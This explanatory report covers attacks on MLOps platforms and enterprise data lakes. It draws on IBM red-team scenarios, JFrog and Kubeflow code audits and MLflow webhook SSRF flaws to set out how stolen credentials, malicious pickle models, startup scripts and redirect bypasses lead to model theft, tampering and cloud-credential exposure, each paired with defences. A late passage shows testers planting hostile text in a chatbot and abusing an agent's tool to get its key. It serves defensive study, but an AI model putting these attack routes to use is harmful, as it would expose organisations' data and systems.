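# Attacks on MLOps platforms and enterprise data lakes: how compromised machine learning infrastructure exposes models and data

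## What an MLOps platform connects, and why one break-in can reach so much

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the practice of building, deploying and maintaining machine learning models through a repeatable, largely automated process. An MLOps platform is the software or cloud service that a company's data scientists use to train models, store them, put them into production and monitor their performance. Microsoft runs Azure Machine Learning for its cloud customers, Amazon runs SageMaker and Google runs Vertex AI. MLflow is an open-source platform that companies can run themselves. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on these systems, traces the practice to 2015 and puts its market at $2.2 billion in 2024.

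Companies give an MLOps platform standing access to their data and applications, because training needs a lot of data, often the sensitive kind, and a finished model needs a route into the applications that employees and customers use. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson argue that companies in a hurry to adopt AI have often overlooked security, leaving weak controls and direct connections to sensitive data. Both work at IBM X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their systems.

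### From raw claims to a fraud score

Suppose an insurer wants a model that scores incoming claims for fraud. The insurer is invented, but the components are the ordinary ones.

The work starts in the data lake, a large shared store, usually in the cloud, that holds an organisation's raw and processed data. The insurer's lake contains scanned claims documents, customer records, and the training tables its engineers have prepared from both. These tables have one row for each past claim and a column recording whether it turned out to be fraudulent.

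A data scientist explores these tables in a notebook, an interactive document for writing and running code, usually on a cloud machine. People work informally in notebooks and leave information in them. According to Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, it helps an intruder to find credentials for other services and the addresses of the servers to which the notebook sends its results.

Training on the full tables takes more computing power, so the platform starts a training machine for the job. This machine fetches the training code from the company's code repository, reads the tables from the lake and fits the model. It needs credentials to do this, and Hawkins reports that they are frequently stored in environment variables, settings that programs on the machine can read. Companies also commonly automate pulling new code from the repository and running it, so anyone who can change that code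 can choose what the training machine executes.

The job produces files called model artefacts, which include the weights (the numbers that the model has learned), the configuration and the packaged model. These go into the artefact store. A tracking server records which settings the data scientist chose for the run, how accurate the model was and where its files are. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* explains that MLflow keeps the settings and scores in a database and the large files in the artefact store, which can be ordinary cloud storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

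After a few dozen runs, the insurer picks the best model and enters it in the model registry, the catalogue of model versions. The tracking server often hosts the registry too. Each entry gives the model's name, its version number and a link to the run that produced it. In MLflow, a team can also attach an alias, a movable label such as "champion", to the version meant for production. The production software loads whichever version has the label, so moving the label changes the model that serves customers. An intruder can also use the registry to find out which of several hundred files matters.

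The chosen model then goes behind a serving endpoint, a network address where the claims system sends a claim and gets back a score. Hawkins notes that an intruder who takes over the endpoint can intercept both the data passing through it and the model. The intruder may also be able to use the endpoint's credentials to reach other cloud resources.

The last component is the AI gateway, which has become common as companies mix their own models with rented ones. The insurer uses an outside provider's language model to summarise letters from claimants. The gateway passes these requests to the provider and holds the provider keys, so that individual applications do not have to. Patel and colleagues list gateways, endpoints and monitoring systems among the runtime components that attackers can target. Anyone who controls the gateway can use the keys and read the letters as they pass through.

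### How the components prove who they are

At nearly every step above, one component must show another that it has permission to proceed. The simplest proof is a password or a fixed key. A client can log in to a tracking server with a username and password or with a token, according to the MLflow documentation. Anyone who has a copy of a fixed secret like this can use it from any machine that can reach the server, until somebody changes it.

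An access token is a temporary credential that lets its holder act as a particular user or service. On Azure, a data scientist signs in to Microsoft's identity service, with a second factor if the company requires one, and receives a token to present to Azure Machine Learning. The platform then gives the training machine a separate token, which the machine uses to report back when the job ends. Microsoft limits the machine's token to one workspace, the container for a team's models, data connections and machines. Tokens expire, which is their advantage over passwords, but an intruder who steals a valid one can usually use it without signing in, and so without needing the second factor.

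Software that runs unattended cannot answer a login prompt on a phone, so cloud providers let a machine or service act under a service identity, a cloud account or role with its own permissions. Azure calls this a managed identity, Google Cloud calls it a service account, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses roles. According to Google Cloud, any application on a machine has the authority of the service account attached to it, so an intruder's program gets the same permissions as the training code. One service account can also serve many machines, so giving it broad permissions widens what an intruder can reach from any of them.

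The machine gets its credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that the cloud provider makes available to each machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how software on the machine requests the role's temporary credentials, which AWS replaces automatically before they expire. Google's version returns an access token that carries, by default, every scope set for the machine's service account, though an application can request a narrower one. With this design, nobody needs to write a long-lived key into the code, but being on the machine is enough to get credentials. Rotation limits how long a copied credential stays useful elsewhere, although an intruder who is still on the machine can request the next one.

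An attacker can sometimes steal credentials without being on the machine. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials* describes how attackers can exploit server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests to places the outsider cannot reach. If a web service on the machine fetches any address it is given without checking it, an outsider can give it the metadata service's address and read the credentials in the reply.

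How a training job opens the data lake also affects what a break-in yields. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* sets out several arrangements:

- The workspace can keep a storage key in its vault. Other users of the workspace with sufficient permissions can then retrieve that key.
- The job can run under the data scientist's own identity. The storage logs then show who read what, and the company can give each person different folders.
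- The job can run under the training machine's service identity. The company grants the machine access to private data, and the data scientists need no access themselves.

Giving the machine, rather than each user, access to confidential records prevents a data scientist's stolen password from opening the storage directly. But it also lets anyone who can run code on the machine read data they could not otherwise open. Tying access to a named person requires deliberate setup. Azure uses a stored key wherever one exists, even if the job asks for the user's identity, and uses the machine's identity when there is no key and the job does not specify an identity.

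Tracking servers concentrate access in a similar way. In the usual MLflow set-up, an administrator gives the server its storage credentials once, at start-up, and the server fetches files for all users. According to MLflow, every user therefore gets access to the artefacts the server can reach. Organisations can restrict this access. The UK Ministry of Justice, for example, sends each new user of its tracking server a password, opens each experiment only to the people listed for it, and grants those people access to the relevant storage path.

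### Four harms and the access each one needs

Once inside, an intruder can do four kinds of damage to data and models, only some of which require the ability to change anything.

| Harm | What the intruder does | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Copies raw data or training data | Read access to the data |
| Model theft | Copies a model's files | Read access to the artefact store, directly or through the tracking server |
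| Data poisoning | Changes training data so that the resulting model behaves as the intruder wants | Write access to the training data, before a training run |
| Model tampering | Alters or replaces a stored model file, to change the model's behaviour or to run code when a program loads it | Write access to the artefact store |

Hawkins found that stealing a model from SageMaker required at least read-only access to SageMaker and its underlying storage. Tampering with a model required write access to the storage, but only read access to SageMaker. Strict permissions on the registry therefore do little to protect models if an attacker can write to the underlying storage. The registry still needs protection, because someone who can move the production alias can put a worse version into service without altering a file.

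According to AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors in SageMaker AI*, a SageMaker training job must be able to list, read and write storage, whereas creating a model for serving requires only read access. A company can therefore deny its endpoints write access to the artefact store without losing anything. Its training machines need write access, but the company can limit that access to one location.

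Write access to files can also amount to the right to run programs as somebody else. The storage account of an Azure workspace holds code that the workspace's machines run, so a user who can edit those files can change what the machines do and, through them, reach the workspace's data and credentials. Microsoft warns administrators not to open the storage account to anyone who should not have access to the machines or their identities.

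Published sources name these harms inconsistently. Hawkins and Thompson use "model extraction" to mean copying a model's files, while the US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses it for attacks that extract information about a model, typically by querying it. In NIST's taxonomy, "model poisoning" means control over the model and its parameters, which overlaps with tampering. Hawkins uses the term for replacing a model file with one that runs an intruder's code. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms themselves to traditional cybersecurity. Its taxonomy starts with an attacker who already controls, for example, some of the training data, and does not cover the break-in that could give the attacker this control.

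### What an intruder might want

Hawkins and Thompson list four motives for an attack. Stealing a model and its training data saves the cost of developing one. The data may also be valuable in itself, particularly personal and health information. An intruder can threaten to release private data or models unless the company pays. An intruder who wants to disrupt a service can poison or alter the model it depends on until the service becomes unreliable. Only disruption requires write access, so preventing every unauthorised change would still leave a company exposed to attacks with the other three motives.

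A stolen model can also help criminals commit other crimes, because knowledge of a model makes it easier to craft inputs that get past it. Hawkins gives fraud detection as an example. A fraud ring with a copy of the insurer's model could test invented claims until one scored as honest, without the insurer seeing the failed attempts.

People who attack these platforms for clients inferred these motives from what the platforms hold, so the motives are weaker evidence of what criminals pursue. IBM's four motives leave out computing power, for instance. Elsewhere, Hawkins mentions free computing as a use for a captured endpoint, and Patel and colleagues include attackers who manipulate cloud workloads to drive up the victim's costs.

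### Ten terabytes instead of one

Suppose the insurer's data lake holds 10 terabytes (TB): 7 TB of claims documents, 2 TB of customer records, 0.8 TB of training tables and 0.2 TB of model artefacts. The fraud project needs only the training tables and artefacts, which total 1 TB, but the notebook's service identity can read all 10 TB.

An intruder gets into the notebook, perhaps with a data scientist's stolen login, and runs code that requests credentials from the metadata service, as the project's own code does every day. The intruder then uses those credentials to copy files from the lake. They give access to 10 TB, including 9 TB of documents and records that the project never opens.

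Not every platform does this by default, but it can happen without anyone being reckless. AWS's *What are the minimum permissions that I need for Amazon SageMaker?* explains that the role SageMaker creates for a notebook includes a standard Amazon policy by default. AWS restricts that policy's storage permissions to locations or files with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in the name. The insurer's older tables have other names, so a training job that tries to read them fails until an administrator adds a permission. The administrator can fix the error by granting access to one folder, but granting access to everything also prevents similar errors later.

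On Google Cloud, excess permissions can come from default settings. New machines get a default service account unless the customer chooses otherwise, and in some organisations this account automatically receives Editor, a broad role covering the whole project. Google Cloud advises customers to turn off this automatic grant. It is off by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024 but may still be on in older ones.

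The insurer's data scientist also saved the password for the model registry in the notebook, in plain text. Other teams keep their pricing and cancellation-prediction models in a separate storage account. The notebook's identity cannot read that account, but the tracking server can, and it fetches files for anyone who logs in. With the password, the intruder adds those models to the 10 TB.

Each route needs its own repair. Limiting the service identity to the project's 1 TB would protect the claims documents and customer records, but the intruder could still use the password to reach the other teams' models. Moving the password to a secrets manager and limiting the login to the fraud team's own models would protect the other teams' models, but not the lake. Even with both repairs, the intruder could still reach the project's 1 TB, because the project cannot run without access to it.

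The number of terabytes an intruder can reach is a fair measure of how much they can steal, but a poor measure of the harm they can do by tampering. Suppose the notebook's identity can read the whole lake but write only to the 0.2 TB of artefacts. An intruder using that identity could steal all the data but could not poison the training tables, which are read-only. They could still corrupt every fraud score the insurer produces by replacing one artefact file of a few megabytes.

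### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how often real companies resemble this insurer comes from several kinds of sources, which answer different questions. Red-team exercises, code audits and research on managed cloud services show what is possible, usually under conditions that the researchers chose. Internet scans estimate how common exposure is, but an exposed server has not necessarily been broken into. Evidence of what attackers do comes from decoy servers, which attract mostly those who search the internet at random, and from case reports, which cover only the intrusions that somebody noticed and published. Controlled experiments can test which defences work, but their models and data sets may be much simpler than a company's own. Patel and colleagues similarly distinguish in their survey between threats that have materialised and threats that remain theoretical.

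## Red-team exercises with stolen credentials

IBM X-Force Red published two studies of attacks on MLOps platforms in 2025. In January, Hawkins and Thompson covered Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. A follow-up, which Hawkins presented at the Troopers security conference on 26 June, added SageMaker and MLflow and looked more closely at how an intruder moves between components.

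Both studies begin when the intruder already has a valid credential, such as a password, an access token or a key. The testers then use the platform's ordinary functions to list the models, look one up and download it, so they don't need to exploit a software flaw. Hawkins and Thompson used a user's normal access rather than a flaw, reported earlier by Nitesh Surana of the security company Trend Micro, that caused Azure Machine Learning to record some credentials in plain text.

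Hawkins lists places where an intruder might find credentials, including shared drives, internal wikis, employees' workstations, public code repositories and data leaked in earlier breaches. An intruder can also trick employees into handing over credentials. The January scenarios gave Microsoft, Google and BigML nothing to patch, because the platforms behaved as they should for a user with those permissions, although Infosecurity Magazine's *New Research Highlights Vulnerabilities in MLOps Platforms* presented the scenarios as vulnerabilities. Most of the fixes are therefore up to the customer, who decides what each user and key can access.

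### Three platforms and three ways in

The Azure scenario begins with device code phishing. Device-code sign-in is meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The screen shows a short code, which the user types into Microsoft's sign-in page on a phone or laptop. A phisher starts such a sign-in and persuades an employee to enter the code. The employee signs in on the real Microsoft page, but the access token goes to the phisher.

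In Hawkins and Thompson's version, the victim is a data scientist. Azure Machine Learning accepts the token and treats the testers as the data scientist, so they can copy any model that person can open. Infosecurity Magazine lists multi-factor authentication among the remedies for Azure, but it would do little against this attack, because the victim completes the second step for the attacker. Turning off device-code sign-in for staff who never need it would have stopped the attack. Restricting access to the workspace to the company's own network would also have worked, unless the attacker was already inside it.

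In the BigML scenario, the testers find an API key, a fixed secret that identifies a program to BigML, in a public code repository. They use it to download private datasets from the company's account without ever accessing the company's network. BigML's keys have no expiry date, so a key that a contractor pasted into a repository two years ago still works unless someone has replaced it. BigML also offers keys restricted to chosen resources, and leaking one of those would have exposed much less. Academic researchers had already shown how to imitate BigML models by querying them and studying the predictions, but an intruder with a suitable key can take the model itself.

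The route to Vertex AI is the longest. An employee falls for a phishing message and runs the testers' program. The testers then gain higher privileges through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers on a company network, and use them to reach a machine learning engineer's workstation. Google's command-line software keeps the engineer's access tokens there. With a stolen token, the testers can take any model available to the engineer by having Vertex AI export it to a storage location that the engineer's account can reach, then downloading the files.

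Limiting the engineer's account to a few models would have reduced the loss. But by this stage the testers had elevated privileges on the company's network and could presumably have reached many other systems, including file servers and other employees' machines. The Vertex AI scenario is therefore less informative about MLOps platforms than the Azure one, in which deceiving a single employee was enough.

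Hawkins and Thompson also demonstrate data poisoning from the same starting point. IBM released its test tool so that companies could rehearse the attacks.

### Seven scenarios in the training environment

In the June study, Hawkins describes seven scenarios that he and his colleagues have carried out in client engagements. Two end in model theft, three take the intruder from one system to another, and two involve model tampering.

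To steal a model from MLflow, the testers need only a username and password for the tracking server. They list the models in the registry, choose one and download all its artefacts. They need no credentials for the artefact store, because the server fetches the files for them. Restricting each login to its own team's models would limit the theft.

On SageMaker, the testers start with AWS keys that they find in the client's public GitLab account. The keys must have read access to both SageMaker and the storage that holds the model files. The testers look up a model in the registry, find where its files are stored and copy them. Hawkins points out that a stolen model may itself contain passwords or other secrets, so a theft can lead to further break-ins. Keeping the keys out of public code would have prevented this entry, and the testers could not have copied the files using a key without access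 to the storage.

In one scenario, the testers move laterally from Azure Machine Learning to MLflow. As in the Vertex AI case, they get in by phishing and use Active Directory to reach a workstation, this time a data scientist's. They steal the data scientist's Azure credentials, log in and open a notebook that sends its results to an MLflow server. The notebook contains the server's password in plain text, as at the invented insurer, and the testers can use it to log in to MLflow and steal models.

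The insurer is also responsible for the repairs, which are to move the password into a secrets manager and limit what the MLflow login can do. The limits matter even with a secrets manager, because an intruder who can run code in the notebook may be able to request the password.

In another scenario, the testers move from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's. After a phishing attack, they find an access key for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and managing code, on a shared drive. They use it to find a machine learning project's repository and add their own instructions to one of its files. The training environment, which runs on Amazon SageMaker, fetches new code from the repository either automatically or when an employee requests it. When it runs the altered file, the testers gain control of the training machine.

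SageMaker never checks the testers' identity in this attack because they never log in to it. It runs code from the repository, which accepts changes from anyone who holds the key. From the training machine, the testers could look for the credentials that such machines often keep in their settings, but Hawkins ends the scenario without copying files from a data lake. Requiring a second employee to approve each change before the training machine ran it could have stopped the attack, and so could a read-only key.

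The remaining lateral movement scenario starts with AWS keys in a public GitHub account. SageMaker allows an administrator to attach a start-up script to a notebook machine, usually to install software. The script runs with full control of the machine, so the testers gain the same control by stopping a notebook, attaching their own script and restarting it. Hawkins automated this attack, which Or Azarzar had described in 2021. It requires administrative rights over SageMaker, so a company could have prevented it by withholding those rights from the leaked keys. According to the January study, defenders lacked public detection rules for attacks on these platforms. A public rule now exists for at least this attack, Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content*.

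The two tampering scenarios, one on SageMaker and one on Azure Machine Learning, follow the same steps. The testers download a model and look for a file in pickle, a common Python format that can run code when loaded. They replace this file with one containing their own instructions and upload it to the original location. When the company next deploys the model, the serving endpoint loads the new file, which gives the testers control of the endpoint. On SageMaker, they start with the AWS keys from the theft scenario, now with permission to write to storage. On Azure, they start with a data scientist's token obtained by device code phishing.

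Both demonstrations show that an intruder can run code on an endpoint, but not that an intruder can quietly change a model's predictions. Hawkins replaced the whole model file as a simple proof of concept, and a company would probably investigate if its fraud model suddenly stopped returning scores. He suggests adding the instructions to the existing model instead, which would be harder to notice. He also advises testers to try this attack outside production, so the client engagements may reveal little about how a live service would respond.

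### Why read access to SageMaker was enough

To the minimum permissions for theft and tampering on SageMaker, given earlier, Hawkins adds those for taking over a notebook machine.

| Attack | Access to SageMaker | Access to storage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | Read-only | Read-only |
| Replacing a model file with one that runs code | Read-only | Read and write |
| Taking over a notebook machine with a start-up script | Administrative | None listed separately |

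An intruder can run code on the company's machines by replacing a model file or by attaching a start-up script. Only attaching the script requires permission to change anything in SageMaker.

An MLflow registry entry only links to a training run, whose files are stored separately, and Hawkins's slides show the same arrangement in SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning. SageMaker checks a user's permissions when the user tries to edit the entry, but only the storage service checks them when the user overwrites the model file. The entry's name, version and location stay the same, and SageMaker loads whatever file it finds at that location. An intruder needs to read the registry only to find out which file to replace.

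A company can catch the substitution by recording a digital fingerprint of each file when it registers the model, then checking the file against that fingerprint before loading it. The company has to store the fingerprint somewhere the intruder cannot write, or the intruder can replace the fingerprint too.

These minimums are given as Amazon's ready-made permission sets, and the storage sets cover every storage location in an account. An intruder could probably succeed with fewer permissions. Hawkins's query for detecting model theft looks for four actions: listing the models, viewing a model's details, checking whether the storage keeps old versions of files, and fetching a file. His query for tampering adds a fifth, writing a file. Restricting a user to one storage location therefore limits which models that user can steal or alter, but does not prevent attacks on the models stored there.

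Read-only access can be enough to steal models. If the insurer from the previous section gave an outside auditor Amazon's read-only permissions for SageMaker and storage, the auditor couldn't change anything but could copy every model. Anyone who stole the auditor's credentials could do the same.

*Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the security-testing company NetSPI, shows how an intruder could use a similar gap on Azure, which Microsoft warns administrators about. NetSPI found that an intruder with write access to a workspace's storage account could edit the workspace's notebooks, whatever their permissions on Azure Machine Learning itself. If a notebook runs on a schedule, the intruder's code runs without any employee opening it. Otherwise the intruder has to wait for the owner to run the notebook. The code can then obtain an access token for the person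 running the notebook or for the machine's service identity.

NetSPI also traced the attack closer to the data than Hawkins did. Anyone with write permission on an Azure workspace can retrieve the credentials stored in it, which can include those for data lakes and databases. An intruder who could edit one notebook might therefore obtain its owner's token, use it to collect the stored credentials, and then use those to open the data lake. Orca Security, a cloud security company, reported the underlying design to Microsoft. Microsoft considers the design intentional but has since made jobs run from a snapshot of their code to reduce the risk.

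### Whether stolen credentials would be as bad anywhere

A sceptic could argue that these studies prove very little. Anyone who steals an employee's login can do what the employee can do, whether the system holds models, payroll records or email. IBM's scenarios also start the way ordinary intrusions do, with phishing, keys in public code, passwords on shared drives and weak control of Active Directory. A company that fixed these problems would block most of the scenarios without knowing anything about machine learning.

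The objection is right about how intruders get in, and largely right about theft. Copying a model from SageMaker with a stolen key is much like copying any other file from Amazon's storage. The main difference is the file's value. Training may have taken months and used data that competitors lack, and the finished model may fit into one download. Hawkins and Thompson give the example of a thief trading on a stolen model that predicts commodity prices.

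The objection is weaker for tampering. An intruder with a stolen login to a shared drive can usually change documents, but no server will run them as programs. On an MLOps platform, permission to save a model file can be enough to run code on a production machine.

Hawkins and Thompson compare this to a related problem software companies have with the systems that build and release their code. A reviewer can read a changed line of code and ask why it is there, but can't tell by reading millions of weights that one set has replaced another. Companies that require approval for each code change may have no equivalent for model files, which training jobs constantly write and overwrite.

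A data scientist's job also makes an intruder harder to spot. Downloading 800 gigabytes of customer records would be strange for someone in payroll, but a data scientist may do it for a training run. The four actions in Hawkins's query for model theft are also the steps a data scientist takes to compare last month's model with this month's. He therefore has to look for the whole sequence from one user and one network address within 24 hours, and some legitimate work will also match.

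Because the components are linked, an attacker with a stolen login can reach systems beyond the one it belongs to. A data scientist's Azure account led to an MLflow server, and a key for Microsoft's code service led to a machine in Amazon's cloud. Other business systems have such links too, but machine learning projects need many because they combine code, data and computing power that different teams often manage.

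All this concerns companies that have models of their own. According to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy on its work for clients, most organisations instead use outside language models as they come or build them into larger systems, though the number that train models is gradually growing. At one client, managers had asked the security team to prevent model theft and poisoning of the training data, but the application sent its requests to an outside provider, so the client had no model to steal or training data to poison. Mandiant concludes that companies' most pressing problems are often gaps in basic security, such as having no inventory of their AI systems, and rarely attacks such as model theft.

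### Missing figures and later exercises

It is realistic to assume that an intruder can get valid credentials. According to HaystackID, a legal data company, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* attributes 23% of intrusions into cloud systems to voice phishing, 16% to stolen credentials and 15% to email phishing, for a total of 54%. These figures cover cloud systems in general, and phishing does not always yield a password or token. Databricks (2026), which sells a data and machine learning platform, also puts account takeover first in its list of threats to customers.

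How often an intruder with stolen credentials would succeed is much less clear. Hawkins says his team has used the seven scenarios with clients, which is good evidence that the paths exist outside a laboratory. But he does not say how many clients there were, what kinds of companies they were, how often each attack failed or how often the defenders noticed. A study like this also presents only the scenarios that worked. If testers started from a data scientist's workstation at 20 companies, what IBM has published would be consistent with their reaching a model at 18 of them or at only two. The first result would mean that the problem is close to universal, and the second that a typical company's permissions stop the attack.

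The detection results would matter as much. Hawkins shows that his queries detect his own demonstrations, but not whether a client's security staff noticed an attack while it was under way. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published such results from exercises at two critical infrastructure organisations, though these did not concern MLOps platforms. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers took full control of both networks and broke into both cloud environments. One organisation's security staff isolated the affected machines within minutes, while the other organisation learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it afterwards.

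According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*, the stronger of the two organisations CISA tested stopped the first intrusion, and the testers then continued as if an attacker had got in. IBM's studies start from a similar assumption. This is a sensible way to test inner defences, but it skips the stage at which the stronger organisation succeeded. Based on the final results alone, the two organisations would have scored the same.

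Later exercises by other teams add examples but not the missing rates. Praetorian, another company that clients hire to attack their systems, found a platform for hosting, training and deploying models during one such job, and warns that these platforms are often designed to favor ease of use over isolation. In the conference talk *Weaponizing SageMaker AI*, Peled described how SageMaker's quick set-up could expose an entire AWS account, though this was research on default settings and not an attack on a client.

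In 2025, Mandiant's testers worked mostly on chatbots, business software and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. In one case, the testers exploited a server-side request forgery flaw in a tool that a chatbot used, and recovered the key the agent used to look up service tickets, some of them sensitive. In another, they planted hostile text in a chatbot conversation. The chatbot handled the text safely at first, but when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, the system loaded the original text in a browser on the server, which gave them access to other cloud resources.

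Unlike IBM's testers, Mandiant's had to exploit software flaws in these two cases. Once they controlled an AI component, however, they could use its standing access to other systems, as IBM's testers had.

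## Code audits of open-source platforms

IBM's testers began with a stolen login or key and then used each platform much as its owner would. Code auditors search for flaws that would give an intruder similar access without stolen credentials. They read the source code and usually demonstrate the serious flaws on their own machines. Anyone can audit MLflow and other open-source platforms because the code is public.

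### Dangerous features and ordinary mistakes

*From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) describes how researchers at JFrog, which sells tools for storing and scanning software, attacked six of the most popular open-source MLOps platforms. The work led to more than 20 CVEs, which are public identifiers for individual disclosed software flaws.

JFrog sorts its findings into inherent vulnerabilities, which come from a format or process working as its designers intended, and implementation vulnerabilities, which are programming mistakes the developers can patch.

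The main inherent weakness is that loading a model can run code. IBM's testers used pickle files in their tampering attacks, but JFrog found that most model formats in use can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. Its researchers built a model for Keras, a widely used machine learning library, that opened the computer's calculator when loaded. No patch can remove this weakness without changing what the format does. A company can switch to a format that does not run code on loading, such as Safetensors, or treat anyone allowed to upload a model as someone allowed to run programs.

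CVE-2024-27132, in MLflow, is an example of an implementation flaw. An MLflow recipe is a text file of settings, which should be safe to use. But MLflow displayed content from the recipe without filtering it, so an attacker could hide a script there that ran in the browser of anyone who used the recipe. Such a script can usually do little harm, but in Jupyter, the popular notebook software, it can add a block of code to the notebook and run it on the machine that hosts the notebook. MLflow's developers could fix the missing filter, but Jupyter runs code from its own page by design. JFrog therefore advises treating any script-injection flaw in a machine learning library as a possible way to run code on the host machine.

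The two categories overlap more than JFrog suggests. According to JFrog, inherent vulnerabilities get no CVE and no patch. Yet GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* includes eight entries from 2024 about malicious models that run code when somebody uses them. Each entry gives the affected versions as a certain release "or newer", so these flaws had CVE numbers even though no upgrade would fix them. Developers can also make a dangerous feature optional. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models and datasets, had a library that by default ran a script supplied with a dataset when a user loaded it. Since version 2.20.0, the user has to allow this explicitly.

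JFrog counts missing logins as implementation flaws. In their default configurations, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow let anyone who could reach them over the network run code. Training pipelines are built to run users' code, but these platforms did not check who the user was. Their developers expected customers to keep the platforms on a trusted network or add a login. Most of these gaps never received a CVE, and the developers of Ray, a system for distributing computing work across many machines, disputed the CVE it received.

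How much a malicious model could reach depended on the platform. KServe and Seldon Core both serve models from containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. JFrog's researchers could take over a container on either platform by uploading a model that ran code. KServe isolated each model, so the researchers could not reach other models or datasets without another flaw, such as one in the operating system. Seldon Core kept all its models in the same container, so an attacker could copy the other models or change their outputs.

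Uploading a new model usually takes fewer permissions than editing an existing one. If the insurer served its models from a shared container, a contractor with permission to deploy a test model could have copied or corrupted the fraud model. Separate containers would have confined the damage to the contractor's own model.

### The Kubeflow audit

Kubeflow is a set of open-source components for machine learning on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a cluster of machines. In *Kubeflow Security Audit*, Korczynski and Korczynski (2025) examined six projects, which cover pipelines, notebooks, data processing, training, automated model tuning, and the model registry. Both work at Ada Logics, a London security company. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports Kubeflow, paid for the work. OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges audits of open-source software, published the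 report in June 2026.

The audit ran from August to September 2025. The auditors first worked out who might attack each component, including ordinary users of the cluster and outsiders who control the cloud storage it reads from. Then they read the code by hand and used an automated tool to rate how safely each project develops its software. For four of the six projects, they also set up fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to see what makes it crash.

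Auditors reported 14 findings in Kubeflow: three critical, seven moderate, two low and two informational. The critical findings are less alarming for a company that runs Kubeflow than the label suggests. Two of them concern the systems on which Kubeflow's developers test proposed code changes. An outsider could have run commands on one of these systems. From the other, they could have stolen a secret and perhaps taken over the training component's code repository. The attacker might then have planted code in software that many companies install, but could not have used either flaw to enter a platform that was already running.

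The third critical finding concerns Katib (the tuning component) and the software behind Kubeflow's notebooks. Both are supposed to accept requests only from logged-in users, but they check only that a request contains a username, without asking for a password or token to prove it. Katib then applies the named user's permissions, so anyone who could send requests directly to Katib and knew a colleague's username could act with that colleague's permissions. Elsewhere in the report, the auditors warn that a failure of Katib's permission checks could expose other users' results, including sensitive datasets and model parameters.

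They recommend that both services require a secret, such as a token, and take the username from that. They found the problem too late to assess it fully. They rated it critical so that Kubeflow's developers would follow it up, and say that the rating could change a lot. The severity depends largely on whether other software filters requests before they reach these services. For example, a separate login service that overwrites the username in every incoming request would stop an outsider from inventing one.

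A finding of moderate severity bears more directly on stored models. When KServe downloads a model from Google's cloud storage, it uses each file's name to decide where to save the file. Google allows almost any characters in a name, including the ones that mean "go up one folder". An attacker who can write to the storage can therefore name a file so that KServe saves it outside the model's folder, replacing any file already there. The auditors demonstrated this by overwriting a mock password file with a version that changed a guest account's permissions group. They found the same mistake in Kubeflow Pipelines and, after a quick look, in KServe's code for Amazon storage.

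Hawkins showed that an intruder with write access to storage could run code by replacing a model file. The KServe attack starts from the same access, but the defences against Hawkins's attack would not stop it. A safe file format would not help, because the attack works through the file's name rather than its contents. Checking the model's fingerprint before loading it would be too late, because KServe would already have overwritten another file during the download. To prevent the attack, KServe would have to reject any name that leads outside the model's folder. How much an attacker gains depends on which other files the downloading program has permission to change.

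It is hard to tell how much of this Kubeflow has fixed. The audit's summary table lists all 14 findings as "Reported", but the detailed pages mark one as fixed (a diagnostic page that the model registry left open by default) and another as resolved (a private key in the registry's source code). The auditors also found that 19 components of their test installation had no rules limiting their network traffic. In the announcement of release 26.03.1, Kubeflow reports fixing these rules for several of these components, including the login services. OSTIF reports that 97% of the 112 findings from a year of audits of the foundation's projects were fixed, but an average over many projects is weak evidence about Kubeflow.

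### How MLflow's webhooks exposed cloud credentials

The Kubeflow auditors also found two server-side request forgery flaws, the type that attackers used against MLflow in August 2026. If the insurer's tracking server had such a flaw, an outsider could use it to reach internal databases, management pages and the metadata service.

In Kubeflow Pipelines, a user with permission to create pipelines could give the server a web address from which to fetch a pipeline's definition, and the server fetched it without checking where the address led. Korczynski and Korczynski advised the developers to block internal addresses and to repeat the check whenever a website redirected the server to another address. A few months later, MLflow's developers fixed a similar flaw but left out the repeated check. OSTIF had not yet published the audit, so MLflow's developers could not have taken the advice from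 it.

MLflow's flaw was in its webhooks, which notify another system when something changes in the model registry, such as when somebody registers a new model. A team supplies a web address, and the server sends a message to it. According to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-2393, MLflow accepted any address. A logged-in attacker could enter the address of the metadata service or another internal system, and the server would contact it.

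MLflow 3.10.0, released on 20 February 2026, added a check in which the server looks up the webhook's address and refuses it if it is internal. The CVE record was published on 11 May. Its description lists versions before 3.9.0 as affected, but its version field lists those before 3.10.0. A company that relied on the description could have upgraded only to 3.9.0, which lacks the fix.

The new check covered only the address that the user entered. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*, an attacker could pass it by entering the address of a public website they controlled. When MLflow sent its message, the website replied with a redirect to an internal address, and MLflow followed it without checking again. An attacker could also bypass the check because MLflow looked up the website's name twice, once for the check and again when it connected. An attacker who controlled the name could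 make it point to a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second.

This was more serious because MLflow's function for testing webhooks shows the user the response. An attacker could redirect the test to the metadata service, and MLflow would return the credentials of the machine's service identity as the test result. According to SecureLayer7, attackers could also use some types of redirect to send data to internal management services, though without seeing the response.

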